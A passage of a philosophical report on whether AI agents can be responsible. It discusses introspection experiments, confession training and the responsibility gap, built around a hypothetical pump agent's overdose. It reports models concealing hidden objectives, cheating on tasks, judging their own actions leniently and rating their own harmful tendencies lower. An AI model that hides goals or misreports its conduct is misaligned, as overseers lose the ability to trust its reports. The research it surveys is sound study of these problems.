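| The model's record in other situations | That model's | An outside model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's own | The model | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | The model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Each answering model's own | The other models | 0.35 |

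More information helped, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. The only consistent effect of saying "you" was that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which described themselves no better than the smaller models did.

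In some evaluations, the models behaved nearly alike, so there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. But in the evaluations of following policies while using tools, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Those tasks are long, and the models saw only how each one began, so their poor predictions may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

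These results need not contradict Betley's. A model that has learned to take risks everywhere has only one general tendency to report, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates that varied by situation. They also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. If the pump agent said that it tends to misread smudged orders, the hospital would learn about as much as it would from the agent's opinion of AI agents in general.

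### Intended and inserted words

Some systems let a user write the beginning of a model's answer (a prefill). Lindsey used prefills to test whether models can tell what they meant to say. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered, correctly, that they had not.

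A model could get this right just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether this was the explanation, Lindsey altered the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, by adding a pattern that represents bread at the point where the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. The visible conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

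Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the right pattern after the forced answer. The model's judgment therefore seems to depend partly on a record of what it had been about to output. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in other models.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting, and in some trials they began the answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. As a model processes a question, it stores intermediate results that it uses later. The researchers replaced these with the results from a different question, which asked specifically about haggis.

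Before the replacement, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99, across five topics, that its answer was prefilled. Afterwards, this probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen a food freely, giving it the stored results from the haggis question could also make it disown its answer. This happened in all eight topics tried, though not at every point where the researchers made the replacement.

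The comparison between plan and result resembles the one that many psychologists think produces the human sense of agency. But the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict, since replacing the stored results worked even after it had finished its answer. Both experiments also used short conversations. An agent's record of a night's work mixes its own words with orders, files and messages from other programs, and nobody knows how well models can recognize their own actions in such a record.

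Critics have focused on the broader claim that models can notice changes to their own internal states. Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

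Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. They then added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. The models often reported an injected thought here too. They still confused the two cases when the possible answers included "someone manipulated the text", so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts and found that models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple".

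This criticism is weaker against the prefill experiments. If Opus 4.1 had been responding only to oddness, an extra disturbance should not have made it more willing to accept an odd word as its own. It accepted the word when the disturbance matched the word, which suggests that the disturbance's content mattered.

Other studies show that a model's reports may reveal little about what is happening inside it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the untrained models' answers were no better than guessing. Yet the information was present in at least two of the models, since a simple classifier could detect the change from their activations with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. A model trained for the task was almost perfect.

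A language model can pass a test of introspection without having a general ability to inspect its own reasoning. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered how OLMo 3 32B processed one of nine sentences and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer of the network and 37.7% when they made it a few layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a classifier could locate such changes better than chance even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the changes leave a trace that is easy to detect.

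### Admitting a fault

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes one way to train models to admit what they have done wrong. In one training example, the question is what the death of cells due to injury or disease is called. If the answer shown is "necrosis", the model learns to confirm that it told the truth. If the answer is "apoptosis", which is wrong, it learns to say that it did not. The researchers drew the follow-up questions and replies at random from a short list of stock phrases.

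A model could learn this lesson by marking the earlier answer as it would mark a stranger's. However, *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the training affected more than quiz answers, since the models also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives. The models had evidently learned more than when to recite a phrase, but they may not have learned that a fault was their own.

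*Split Personality Training* describes OpenAI's work on confessions, in which a model writes a confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, so admitting that it cheated does not lower its reward for the task. According to the paper, models trained this way failed to confess only a small share of their misbehaviour. Confessions are informative only if false ones are also rare, since a model that always confessed would never miss any misbehaviour.

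Separating the rewards makes sense for anyone who wants accurate reports, but it makes a confession weaker evidence of self-attribution. When the nurse tells the inquiry that she skipped the second check, she may lose her licence, and people believe she holds herself answerable partly because she confesses despite that risk. A model's confession doesn't provide this evidence when confessing earns the model a reward.

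*Split Personality Training* proposes a different method, in which an honest persona occupies a separate set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the main model works and on when they want a report, so training the persona cannot change how the main model behaves. However, the system that reports a fault is then not quite the one that committed it, so its report is closer to attribution by others than to self-attribution.

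Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it. The bias was strongest for actions the model had actually just produced, and telling a model that it was the author had little effect. This weak effect suggests that the bias does not come from a belief about authorship. So although people also tend to defend their own choices, the bias is poor evidence that a model attributes the action to itself in this report's sense.

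### Testing an apology

When Opus 4.1 said that "bread" had been an accident, Lindsey counted the answer as an apology. He calls the share of such answers the "apology rate". Nothing was at stake, but this apology is unusually easy to examine because the researcher knows exactly where the word came from and can change what happened inside the model.

Training supplied the apology's wording, and developers train Claude models to resist out-of-character prefills. But the apology often disappeared after Lindsey altered the activations, so it depended on something besides the visible text. A fixed habit of apologising for words that don't fit would have produced the same apology regardless of the change.

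The apology was half right as a causal report. The model had not planned to say "bread", but calling the word an accident suggests that the model had slipped, when somebody else had chosen the word. After the alteration, the report was false, because the model claimed a word that it still had not chosen. In the "bread" example, it gave a reason for thinking of bread, called the reason bizarre and took it back. The participants who came to believe that they had pressed the wrong key made a similar mistake, and some of them also invented memories to support it.

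The experiment did not test whether the model accepted a duty. An unwanted word harms nobody, and Lindsey did not ask the model to put anything right. Calling something an accident can also be a way of declining responsibility. By contrast, when the nurse apologizes, she takes on duties that the family can hold her to, such as answering their letters.

Engineers could test the pump agent's apology in much the same way. They could take two copies with identical logs, let one choose the rate of 50, and insert that command into the other's log. If both apologised in the same words, the apology would be a response to the log. If only the first apologised, and altering its record of what it had planned removed the apology, the engineers would have some reason to treat "I set the rate" as a report of its own act, but they would need further evidence for "I am sorry".

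### Whether this is self-attribution

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues for treating models as moral agents. He says that they consider reasons and change their minds when an argument is good, and that weights, context and chance determine what they do, much as genes, environment and chance determine what people do. He also thinks models would probably behave more consistently with their values if they saw themselves as moral agents, so he wants training data to include arguments that they are morally responsible. He thinks this responsibility probably belongs to the individual instance that made the choice, and he would leave legal accountability with developers, operators and users.

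If this is right, a model could have good reason to hold itself responsible, but it doesn't follow that any model does so now. A system trained on text that calls it responsible will tend to repeat the claim, and the repetition would be no better evidence than the stock admissions in *Spilling the Beans*. It would be stronger evidence if a model that called itself responsible also took more care, because its words would then at least be connected to what it did.

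Ward sets a more demanding standard. He divides self-awareness into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection. Self-reflection means evaluating oneself as an agent in the world and being able to change as a result. Ward found some evidence for the other three in language models, but in 2025 he knew of no evaluation of self-reflection and thought it unclear whether any system at the time was capable of it.

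Self-reflection is close to what the nurse does when she decides she was careless and starts checking everything twice. The prefill experiments come closest to showing that a model can treat an output as its own, since its judgment of whether it intended the output depends on what it had planned. But a model can correctly report that it meant to say something without holding itself answerable for saying it. It is therefore too early to call these abilities self-attribution, though self-attribution may require them.

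The pump agent's behavior after finding its mistake would be better evidence of self-attribution. It might warn the ward before anyone asked and recheck the other pumps it had set that night. Developers could also train an agent to do this, but hospitals train nurses to do it too. It would be hard to show that the agent did these things because the mistake was its own, since a well-designed agent should also raise the alarm about a pump that another program had set.

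## Which sense is the basis of the others

The pump agent's apology would mean more if its choice had caused the overdose and someone could fairly blame it. The three kinds of responsibility seem to be related in this way for people too, although each can occur alone. The table gives an example of each combination.

| The agent's choice caused it | Others hold the agent responsible | The agent holds itself responsible | Example |
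|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The nurse sets the rate to 50, the inquiry disciplines her, and she blames herself |
| Yes | Yes | No | A guard beats a prisoner, a court convicts him, and he feels no guilt |
| Yes | No | Yes | A shoplifter whom nobody suspects is ashamed of the theft |
| Yes | No | No | A walker leaves a gate open, and nobody ever learns how the sheep got onto the road |
| No | Yes | Yes | A suspect comes to believe a false accusation |
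| No | Yes | No | A court convicts a woman of killing a cow by witchcraft, and she knows that she did not |
| No | No | Yes | A boy thinks that his grandmother died because he wished her dead |
| No | No | No | A stranger reads about the overdose in a newspaper |

No two columns always agree, so these kinds of responsibility are distinct. One of them could still be basic if it determined when the others were correct. Most people would say that the court was wrong about the woman, that the boy is wrong about his grandmother, and that the guard ought to feel guilty. Philosophers disagree about what makes such corrections right. Some appeal to facts about the agent, some to other people's responses, and some to the guilt an agent deserves to feel.

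### Starting from facts about the agent

Probably the most natural view is that facts about the agent at the time of acting determine whether she is responsible, and that blame should be based on those facts. David Brink and Dana Nelkin hold a view of this kind. According to Shoemaker's *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017), they treat resentment and similar attitudes as evidence about responsibility, and deny that being responsible consists in attracting them.

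Witch trials provide a simple argument for this view. Suppose every villager believes that a woman killed a cow with a curse, and they try her carefully by their usual rules. She still did not kill the cow. A community can therefore agree that someone is responsible and be wrong, which would be impossible if being responsible just meant being held responsible by the community.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because the villagers are wrong about a cause. They presumably accept that a woman who harmed no cow should not be blamed, so they are mistaken by their own standards. Fischer and Ravizza offer a harder case, a community that resents people with profound intellectual disabilities, or that refuses to resent women and minorities. Its members could know exactly who did what and still seem mistaken.

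If facts come first, we need to specify which facts. Causing harm is not enough, since a small child can do that without being to blame. Many philosophers require that the agent acted knowingly, voluntarily and with control, but Shoemaker argues that people can be blameworthy without meeting these conditions. A workman throws heavy slates off a roof without checking whether anyone is below, and one just misses a passer-by. He seems to be to blame, even though the danger never occurred to him and he did nothing earlier to make himself so oblivious. A man in a cinema who is amused every time a husband on the screen beats his wife also seems to be to blame, although he did not choose to find it funny.

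Moral ignorance also excuses less than the knowledge condition suggests. Shoemaker and David Faraci asked people about the philosopher Susan Wolf's character JoJo, whose father, a cruel dictator, brought him up to share his values. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about 5, compared with about 6 for a man much like the father. Shoemaker admits that some of them may not have been thinking of the kind of blame that involves anger.

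Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, replaces the list of conditions with a capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. This works well for the workman, who could have recognised a reason to look down even though he didn't, but less well for the man in the cinema, who may be able to stop himself laughing but probably can't help being amused.

Agule also thinks that only the agent's state at the time of acting matters. He tests this on two killers. One has been drinking and taking barbiturates for days while armed, and shoots a close friend while delirious. The other, whose parents and public institutions abused and neglected him as a child, coldly murders two teenagers. If we judge them only by their capacities when they fired, the delirious man seems excused and the calculating one blameworthy, but many people think the delirious man is plainly to blame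 and the other only partly. Agule answers that a terrible childhood can damage a man's empathy and sense of risk, leaving him with weaker capacities when he acts. The delirious man's blame is harder to explain without tracing. One could blame him for getting drunk while armed, but many people would blame him for the killing too.

### Starting from other people's responses

P. F. Strawson's account of resentment and gratitude suggests the opposite order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson took Strawson to mean that the practice of holding one another responsible gives people the idea of being responsible, rather than being based on the fact that they are responsible.

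In a crude version of this view, an agent is blameworthy if people would typically be angry with it under standard conditions. Shoemaker has three objections. People who blame someone point to what he did, such as breaking a promise, and it would be bizarre to point to how angry most people would be. Typical anger can also be mistaken, as in the community Fischer and Ravizza describe. Finally, it is hard to say which conditions are standard.

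Wallace doubts that anyone can make sense of facts about responsibility that are wholly separate from human practices yet bind those practices. But because he appeals to fairness, his view doesn't imply that a community is right whenever it is angry. The community can be wrong about whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

Shoemaker holds that to be blameworthy is to merit anger. He compares anger with amusement. A friend's impression of an actor, a cartoon character dropping an anvil on another, and Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* are all funny, but it is hard to find anything they share except that amusement fits them. Incongruity, which some theorists propose, isn't enough, because a Dalí painting is incongruous too and may only baffle people. The careless workman and the man in the cinema are also an odd pair, and Shoemaker thinks they are united by the fact that anger fits both.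 His view allows that people can be angry when anger doesn't fit, just as an audience can laugh at a comedian who isn't funny.

An obvious objection is that the account is circular, because anger fits only people who are already responsible. This objection would succeed against an account based on resentment if resentment included the judgement that someone was to blame. Shoemaker relies on anger because he thinks it need not include that judgement. But people also get angry with cars that won't start, and a natural explanation of why this anger doesn't fit is that cars aren't responsible for anything. Shoemaker could instead say that it doesn't fit because anger represents its target as having acted badly or shown a bad attitude, and a car has done neither. He accepts that facts about the target make anger fit in each case, but he would add that those facts matter only because human beings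 are built to respond to them with anger.

Beglin's *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the “Facts as We Know Them”* sets out a related dilemma from Patrick Todd's *Strawson, Moral Responsibility, and the “Order of Explanation”* (2016). If being responsible depends on whether a community actually holds someone responsible, a community could make small children responsible by blaming them. If it depends instead on whether holding someone responsible is appropriate, libertarians, who think responsibility requires a freedom that determinism would rule out, can agree and add that blame is appropriate only if people have that freedom. Strawson's followers usually want to exclude the libertarian view, but this version of their claim does not. It also allows that a fact about the agent ultimately explains why the agent is responsible.

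De Mesel and Heyndels reply in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility* that practices determine the criteria for being responsible, but whether someone meets them depends on the facts. In the same way, how people use the word "witch" determines that a witch would need evil magic powers, but not whether anyone has them. If everyone started calling chairs "tables", chairs would not turn into tables, although the word "table" would gradually take on a wider meaning. Similarly, a community that knowingly and systematically held severely mentally ill people responsible would not make them responsible. It would have a different concept, which De Mesel and Heyndels write as "responsible*".

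This answers the charge of absurdity but creates another problem. A reformer who told such a community that its blame was unjust would seem to be using a different concept from everyone else, even though she appears to be disagreeing with them. De Mesel and Heyndels reduce the problem by allowing concepts to overlap, so that people can change a practice slightly and still be talking about the same thing. But they think it is misguided to ask whether a community's whole set of criteria is the right one, much as it would be to ask whether English grammar as a whole is correct. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson’s Ethical Naturalism*, defends Strawson but agrees that his view seems to lead to an objectionable relativism, which needs an answer.

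Beglin argues that human practices of blame express basic concerns, such as whether other people act with good will. He compares these practices to the routines of a restaurant kitchen, which express a concern with producing food efficiently and can be criticized if they slow the cooks down. A community that blamed people who could not show good or ill will would fail by the standard of its own concerns. This gives the reformer a better reply, provided that all communities share these concerns. Beglin treats whether they do as an empirical matter, and the reply would not help against imaginary beings who cared about different things.

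### Starting from guilt

Andreas Carlsson argued in 2017 that being blameworthy is, at bottom, deserving to feel guilty. Someone can feel guilty without deserving to, so the boy who wished his grandmother dead is not a counterexample. The idea is appealing in the shoplifter's case because she still seems right to feel guilty, even though nobody else knows enough to be angry with her. Carlsson also uses the painfulness of guilt to explain why blameworthiness requires control, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve to suffer for something they could not control.

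This account can accommodate the guard who feels nothing, because he can deserve guilt he does not feel. Someone who is incapable of guilt, as some psychopaths may be, is a harder case. Shoemaker notes that several philosophers, including Talbert, think such people can be blameworthy even if they cannot recognize moral reasons. Perhaps a psychopath can deserve guilt he cannot feel, just as a bankrupt can owe money he cannot pay. But it would be odd if he were blameworthy because he deserved a feeling he could never have, when his victims are able to feel angry with him. Carlsson must also explain why the guard deserves guilt. The obvious answer is that he chose to beat a prisoner and could have left him alone, which again bases the explanation on facts about the agent.

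Fischer and Ravizza give self-directed attitudes a smaller role but require the agent actually to have them. On their theory, it is not enough for the process behind an action to respond to reasons. The process must also be the agent's own, and he makes it his own by taking responsibility for it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998) they give three conditions for this:

1. He sees himself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
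2. He accepts that he is a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes for how he uses this agency.
3. He bases both beliefs on his evidence in an appropriate way.

Children usually come to see themselves as responsible because adults praise and scold them. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that agents take responsibility for how they make decisions helps them with cases of manipulation. If a scientist secretly implanted a new way of making decisions in someone's brain overnight, that person would not yet have taken responsibility for it, even if the new way responded to reasons. Agule's theory doesn't include this requirement because he rejects any condition tied to the agent's history.

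The guard probably meets the three conditions. They concern how he sees himself in general, so he can accept that people may fairly blame him for some things and still feel no guilt about this beating. But suppose another guard has never seen himself as a fair target of blame. By the second condition, he is not responsible for beating prisoners, even if he knows what he is doing and could easily stop. This seems too generous, because contempt for other people's complaints is usually a reason to blame someone more. Fischer and Ravizza could compare him to a young child who has not yet learned to take part in the practice. But the comparison fits only if he doesn't understand blame, and he may understand it and think it never applies to him.

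The second condition also counts against treating self-attribution as basic. An agent cannot regard itself as a fair target of resentment without some idea of what resentment is and when it is fair, and people get that idea from one another. Causation depends less on the other two senses. The woman did not kill the cow, whatever she or her neighbours think, so blaming her is a mistake. But people can have duties after a harm they did not cause, as the ward's manager does when she answers to the family. And causation alone does not explain why the guard is to blame and a small child who hurt someone would not be. Explaining this requires either an account of the agent's capacities or an account of when anger is fitting, and neither side has shown that its account works without the other.

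### A machine that says it is sorry

Suppose the pump agent causes an overdose, the family blames it, and it says it is sorry. Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, asks how people should regard an android that looks and behaves just like a human. A programmer determines its actions, choices and thoughts, perhaps from moment to moment, and nothing it does surprises him. Wolf concludes that only the objective attitude towards the android would be rational. It may choose what it does, but only because its programmer makes it choose, and it has no ultimate control over its values or personality. Her larger question is whether gratitude and resentment would still make sense if human beings turned out to be determined too.

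*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, objects that an android steered from moment to moment is really a remote-controlled vehicle. Resenting it would be reasonable, because its agency is its operator's and the resentment would be directed at the operator. The pump agent is different because nobody steered it, and its developers neither chose nor expected a rate of 50.

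According to the same discussion, machines that act without an operator still have only "derived" agency. In the main example, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, builds a robot that recognises his friends' faces and shoots everyone else, and it kills a substitute postman. On this view, Ted belongs in a secure hospital and the robot should be scrapped. The same reasoning is applied to every machine that people design, including those whose behaviour develops through reward and punishment. Ted's case is convincing partly because the robot did what he built it to do. The pump agent's developers built it to follow doctors' orders, but it sent a rate that no doctor had ordered. This doesn't make the agent responsible, since a broken motor would also depart from its design, but the developers did not choose the overdose the way Ted chose to have strangers shot.

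If facts about the agent are the basis of responsibility, where the pump agent came from may not matter. Agule holds that responsibility depends on what sort of agent someone is when acting. For software, the question would be whether the system, when it sent 50, could treat the patient's safety as a reason and act on it. The family's anger and the apology would only be evidence about that ability, and weak evidence, because people also get angry with cars and models learn from text how to apologise.

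If other people's responses come first, the crude view implies that an agent becomes responsible once enough people are disposed to blame it, which is a good reason to reject that view. On Shoemaker's account, the anger would have to be fitting, and it is hard to say whether anger could fit a system that may have no attitude towards the patient. The distinction drawn by De Mesel and Heyndels raises the possibility that the word "responsible" could slowly change its meaning if people routinely blamed systems they knew had no will. More and more survey respondents might then call AI agents responsible, even though nothing about the agents had changed.

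The apology matters most on the accounts that start from the agent's view of itself. Carlsson's account would require the pump agent to deserve a painful feeling, and nobody knows whether it can have one. Fischer and Ravizza require beliefs, which software might have without feeling anything. They also require that those beliefs be appropriately based on evidence, and a system that called itself a fair target of blame only because its training text had said so would probably fail that test. It would come closer if it traced the overdose in the pump's log to its own command. But from the log it could learn only that its choices have effects. To accept that the family's blame was fair, it would also need some understanding of what it owed the patient.

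## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm

The patient's family may decide that it is pointless to be angry with the pump agent and look for a person to answer for the overdose. The people who built, bought and supervised the system could each reply that they did not choose the rate of 50 and had no reason to expect it. If all of them are right, the family may have nobody to blame. The philosophers who first described this responsibility gap thought it would grow as machines became more independent.

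### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thinks the rules are fairly clear for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the user control over it. The user is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

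Machines that learn do not fit these rules. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service.

Matthias thinks programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes a conventional program line by line can explain and correct all of it. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she may not know how the program will search the rules, but she can still read them. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so she has to infer its behavior from tests. If the network also learns by trial and error while people use it, she has to let it make mistakes,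 because that is how it improves.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it bombs them knowingly and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an autonomous aircraft does it.

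Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer's orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it chose. Sparrow thinks that holding the machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon that existed or was being designed came close to meeting this condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

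Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows. The brackets show which sense of responsibility each step uses.

1. A community can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. (Attribution by others)
2. An autonomous machine selects some of its actions itself, in ways that its makers and users could not predict. (Responsibility as cause)
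3. Its makers and users therefore did not have enough control over those actions. (A move from responsibility as cause to a condition for attribution by others)
4. A community cannot justly hold the machine responsible either. (Attribution by others)
5. So there is nobody whom a community can justly hold responsible for those actions. (Attribution by others)

Matthias concentrates on the makers and users, and Sparrow makes the argument about the machine. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

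### From "the machine chose it" to "nobody answers for it"

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. The pump agent selected the rate, but a manager had decided to let it do so without a second check. The patient would have kept breathing if either had chosen differently. An injury can depend on several choices at once, so other people may have had some control over the result even if the machine made one of those choices.

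Matthias writes that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself and not to its designer or operator". This may be true if it means that the machine selected the action, but the designer could still be responsible. If it means that the designer has nothing to answer for, Matthias is assuming what he needs to prove. He also says that he will not usually separate moral from legal responsibility, which makes it harder to notice a shift between these two meanings.

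Sparrow is more careful about the senses of "responsibility". He says he means the moral and legal kinds, "not mere causal responsibility". His argument depends instead on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false. Someone who gives a gun to a man who has just threatened to kill his neighbour is partly responsible for the shooting, even though the man decided for himself to fire.

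Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers raises the same doubt. Children in battle make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible. He concludes that nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. Most people would surely blame the commander, and blame him more because he armed children who could not answer for what they did.

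A defender of the gap could reply that the commander is responsible for arming the children but not for any particular killing. Matthias draws a similar distinction in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day.

Responsibility for an earlier act can extend to its results. A drunk driver can be to blame for hitting a cyclist without having foreseen that particular cyclist. Similarly, a vendor that knew its agent sometimes misread orders can be responsible for harm to a patient it did not specifically foresee. Matthias dismisses this sort of statistical knowledge because it offers no guarantee against errors. But the drunk driver didn't know for certain whether he would hit anyone, and he is still to blame because he knowingly took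 a risk he should not have taken.

This leaves a smaller gap, the cases where everyone took only reasonable risks. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is more dangerous. A healthy patient then gets a frightening diagnosis. If the designers did as well as anyone could and disclosed the program's limits, it is hard to see what they did wrong.

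Such cases are not new, however. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Autonomous machines may make blameless accidents more common without creating a new kind of accident.

The pump agent also differs from the lift because running a language model does not ordinarily change its weights. The vendor could therefore test the same version that the hospital would use. The tests could not include every smudged order, and nobody could read the weights to find out what the tests had missed. In this respect the agent is more like a drug with rare side effects than a machine that rewrites itself after sale, and people hold drug companies responsible for how well they test.

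Sparrow anticipates the reply that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon is just taking a risk, as he does when he fires artillery that may miss. He objects that this treats autonomy as unreliability, although armies want such weapons because they expect them to choose targets well. The objection has some force, but an agent can be both independent and reliable. A good sergeant is both, and the officer who sends him out still has to answer for that decision. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, therefore looks for the solution in the military chain of command. A defender of Sparrow can answer that a sergeant who shoots prisoners may stand trial too. If a machine replaces the sergeant, the officer still bears his own share of the responsibility, but nobody bears the sergeant's.

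### Many people who owe an explanation

A responsibility gap would mean that nobody is responsible, not just that investigators cannot work out who is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to establish how much each was responsible for. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

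In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that accidents involving AI produce too many responsible people rather than too few. He relies on what he calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. A careful lorry driver who kills a child, for example, is answerable because he caused the death and all drivers have a duty to prevent accidents. He owes the child's parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

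Kiener argues for this by adapting John Gardner's idea about reasons people fail to act on. A father who has a reason to take his children to the beach today, and doesn't, now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver took all the precautions he should have, but he still failed to do what they were for, which was to avoid hitting anyone. The next best thing for him includes answering to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add insult to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

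He then imagines a crash with two causes. Carol wrote a self-driving car's software, which speeds up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable, as are any testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed. Even someone who contributed only a little has a duty to answer, though the duty may be more pressing for those who contributed more.

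Someone whose mistake had no effect is not answerable. In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a flaw in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Only Dan has to answer for the crash. This agrees with the verdict that Suzy's rock, not Billy's, broke the bottle. But the victims' families would have good reason to question Carol as well, since the same flaw might kill someone next week. Kiener can say that she has a duty to repair the flaw, though his theory doesn't explain why she should have to account for it to the families.

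When many people are answerable for the same harm, demanding an answer from all of them is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one of them can resolve this by volunteering. The volunteer was already answerable, and by stepping forward she gives the others permission to single her out.

Defenders of the responsibility gap will reply that they were asking about blame, and that someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener answers that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap because nobody needs to be. He does not see what blame would add once people reliably answer for the harm they contribute to, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

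This seems right about the cancer program. A patient with a false diagnosis needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps some money, and would gain little from resenting designers who did nothing wrong. It is less convincing about the soldiers who tried to surrender. Sparrow holds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and what that person's reasons were. The engineers can explain why they built the aircraft as they did, and the officer can explain why he sent it. But none of them decided to bomb the column, so none can say what justified the bombing.

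### Makers who take responsibility

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be no human who is clearly to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, and he thinks blaming the system would be pointless. But he argues that its makers should take responsibility because they are morally entangled with what it does.

Goetze argues that a father owes something to the victims of his daughter's robbery, even if he did nothing wrong. In his view, computing professionals are similarly connected to their systems. They choose the training data, decide what behaviour to reward and judge when training is complete, so it is hard to say where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. Their profession also puts them in the best position to foresee and correct harm. If an autonomous drone wrongly kills a child, Goetze thinks its developers, along with the soldiers and politicians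 who authorised its use, owe the family a response. They might apologise, pay compensation and explain what happened. The developers might also change the system or give up military work.

This reply brings in self-attribution, which is missing from the argument for a gap. Its practical advantage is that the patient's family would not have to wait for agreement about blame before somebody wrote to them. It also explains why the makers of an autonomous system can accept praise for the good it does, which is hard to justify if nobody is responsible for the harm it does. Goetze compares the makers to the proud parents of exemplary children.

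But on Goetze's measure of entanglement, the connection and the duty are stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. Oddly, an engineer who takes pride in her profession would then owe the family more than a colleague who did identical work only for the money. Basing the duty on the design choices they both made would be better. It would also bring Goetze close to Kiener's view that people must answer for harm they contributed to and had a duty to guard against.

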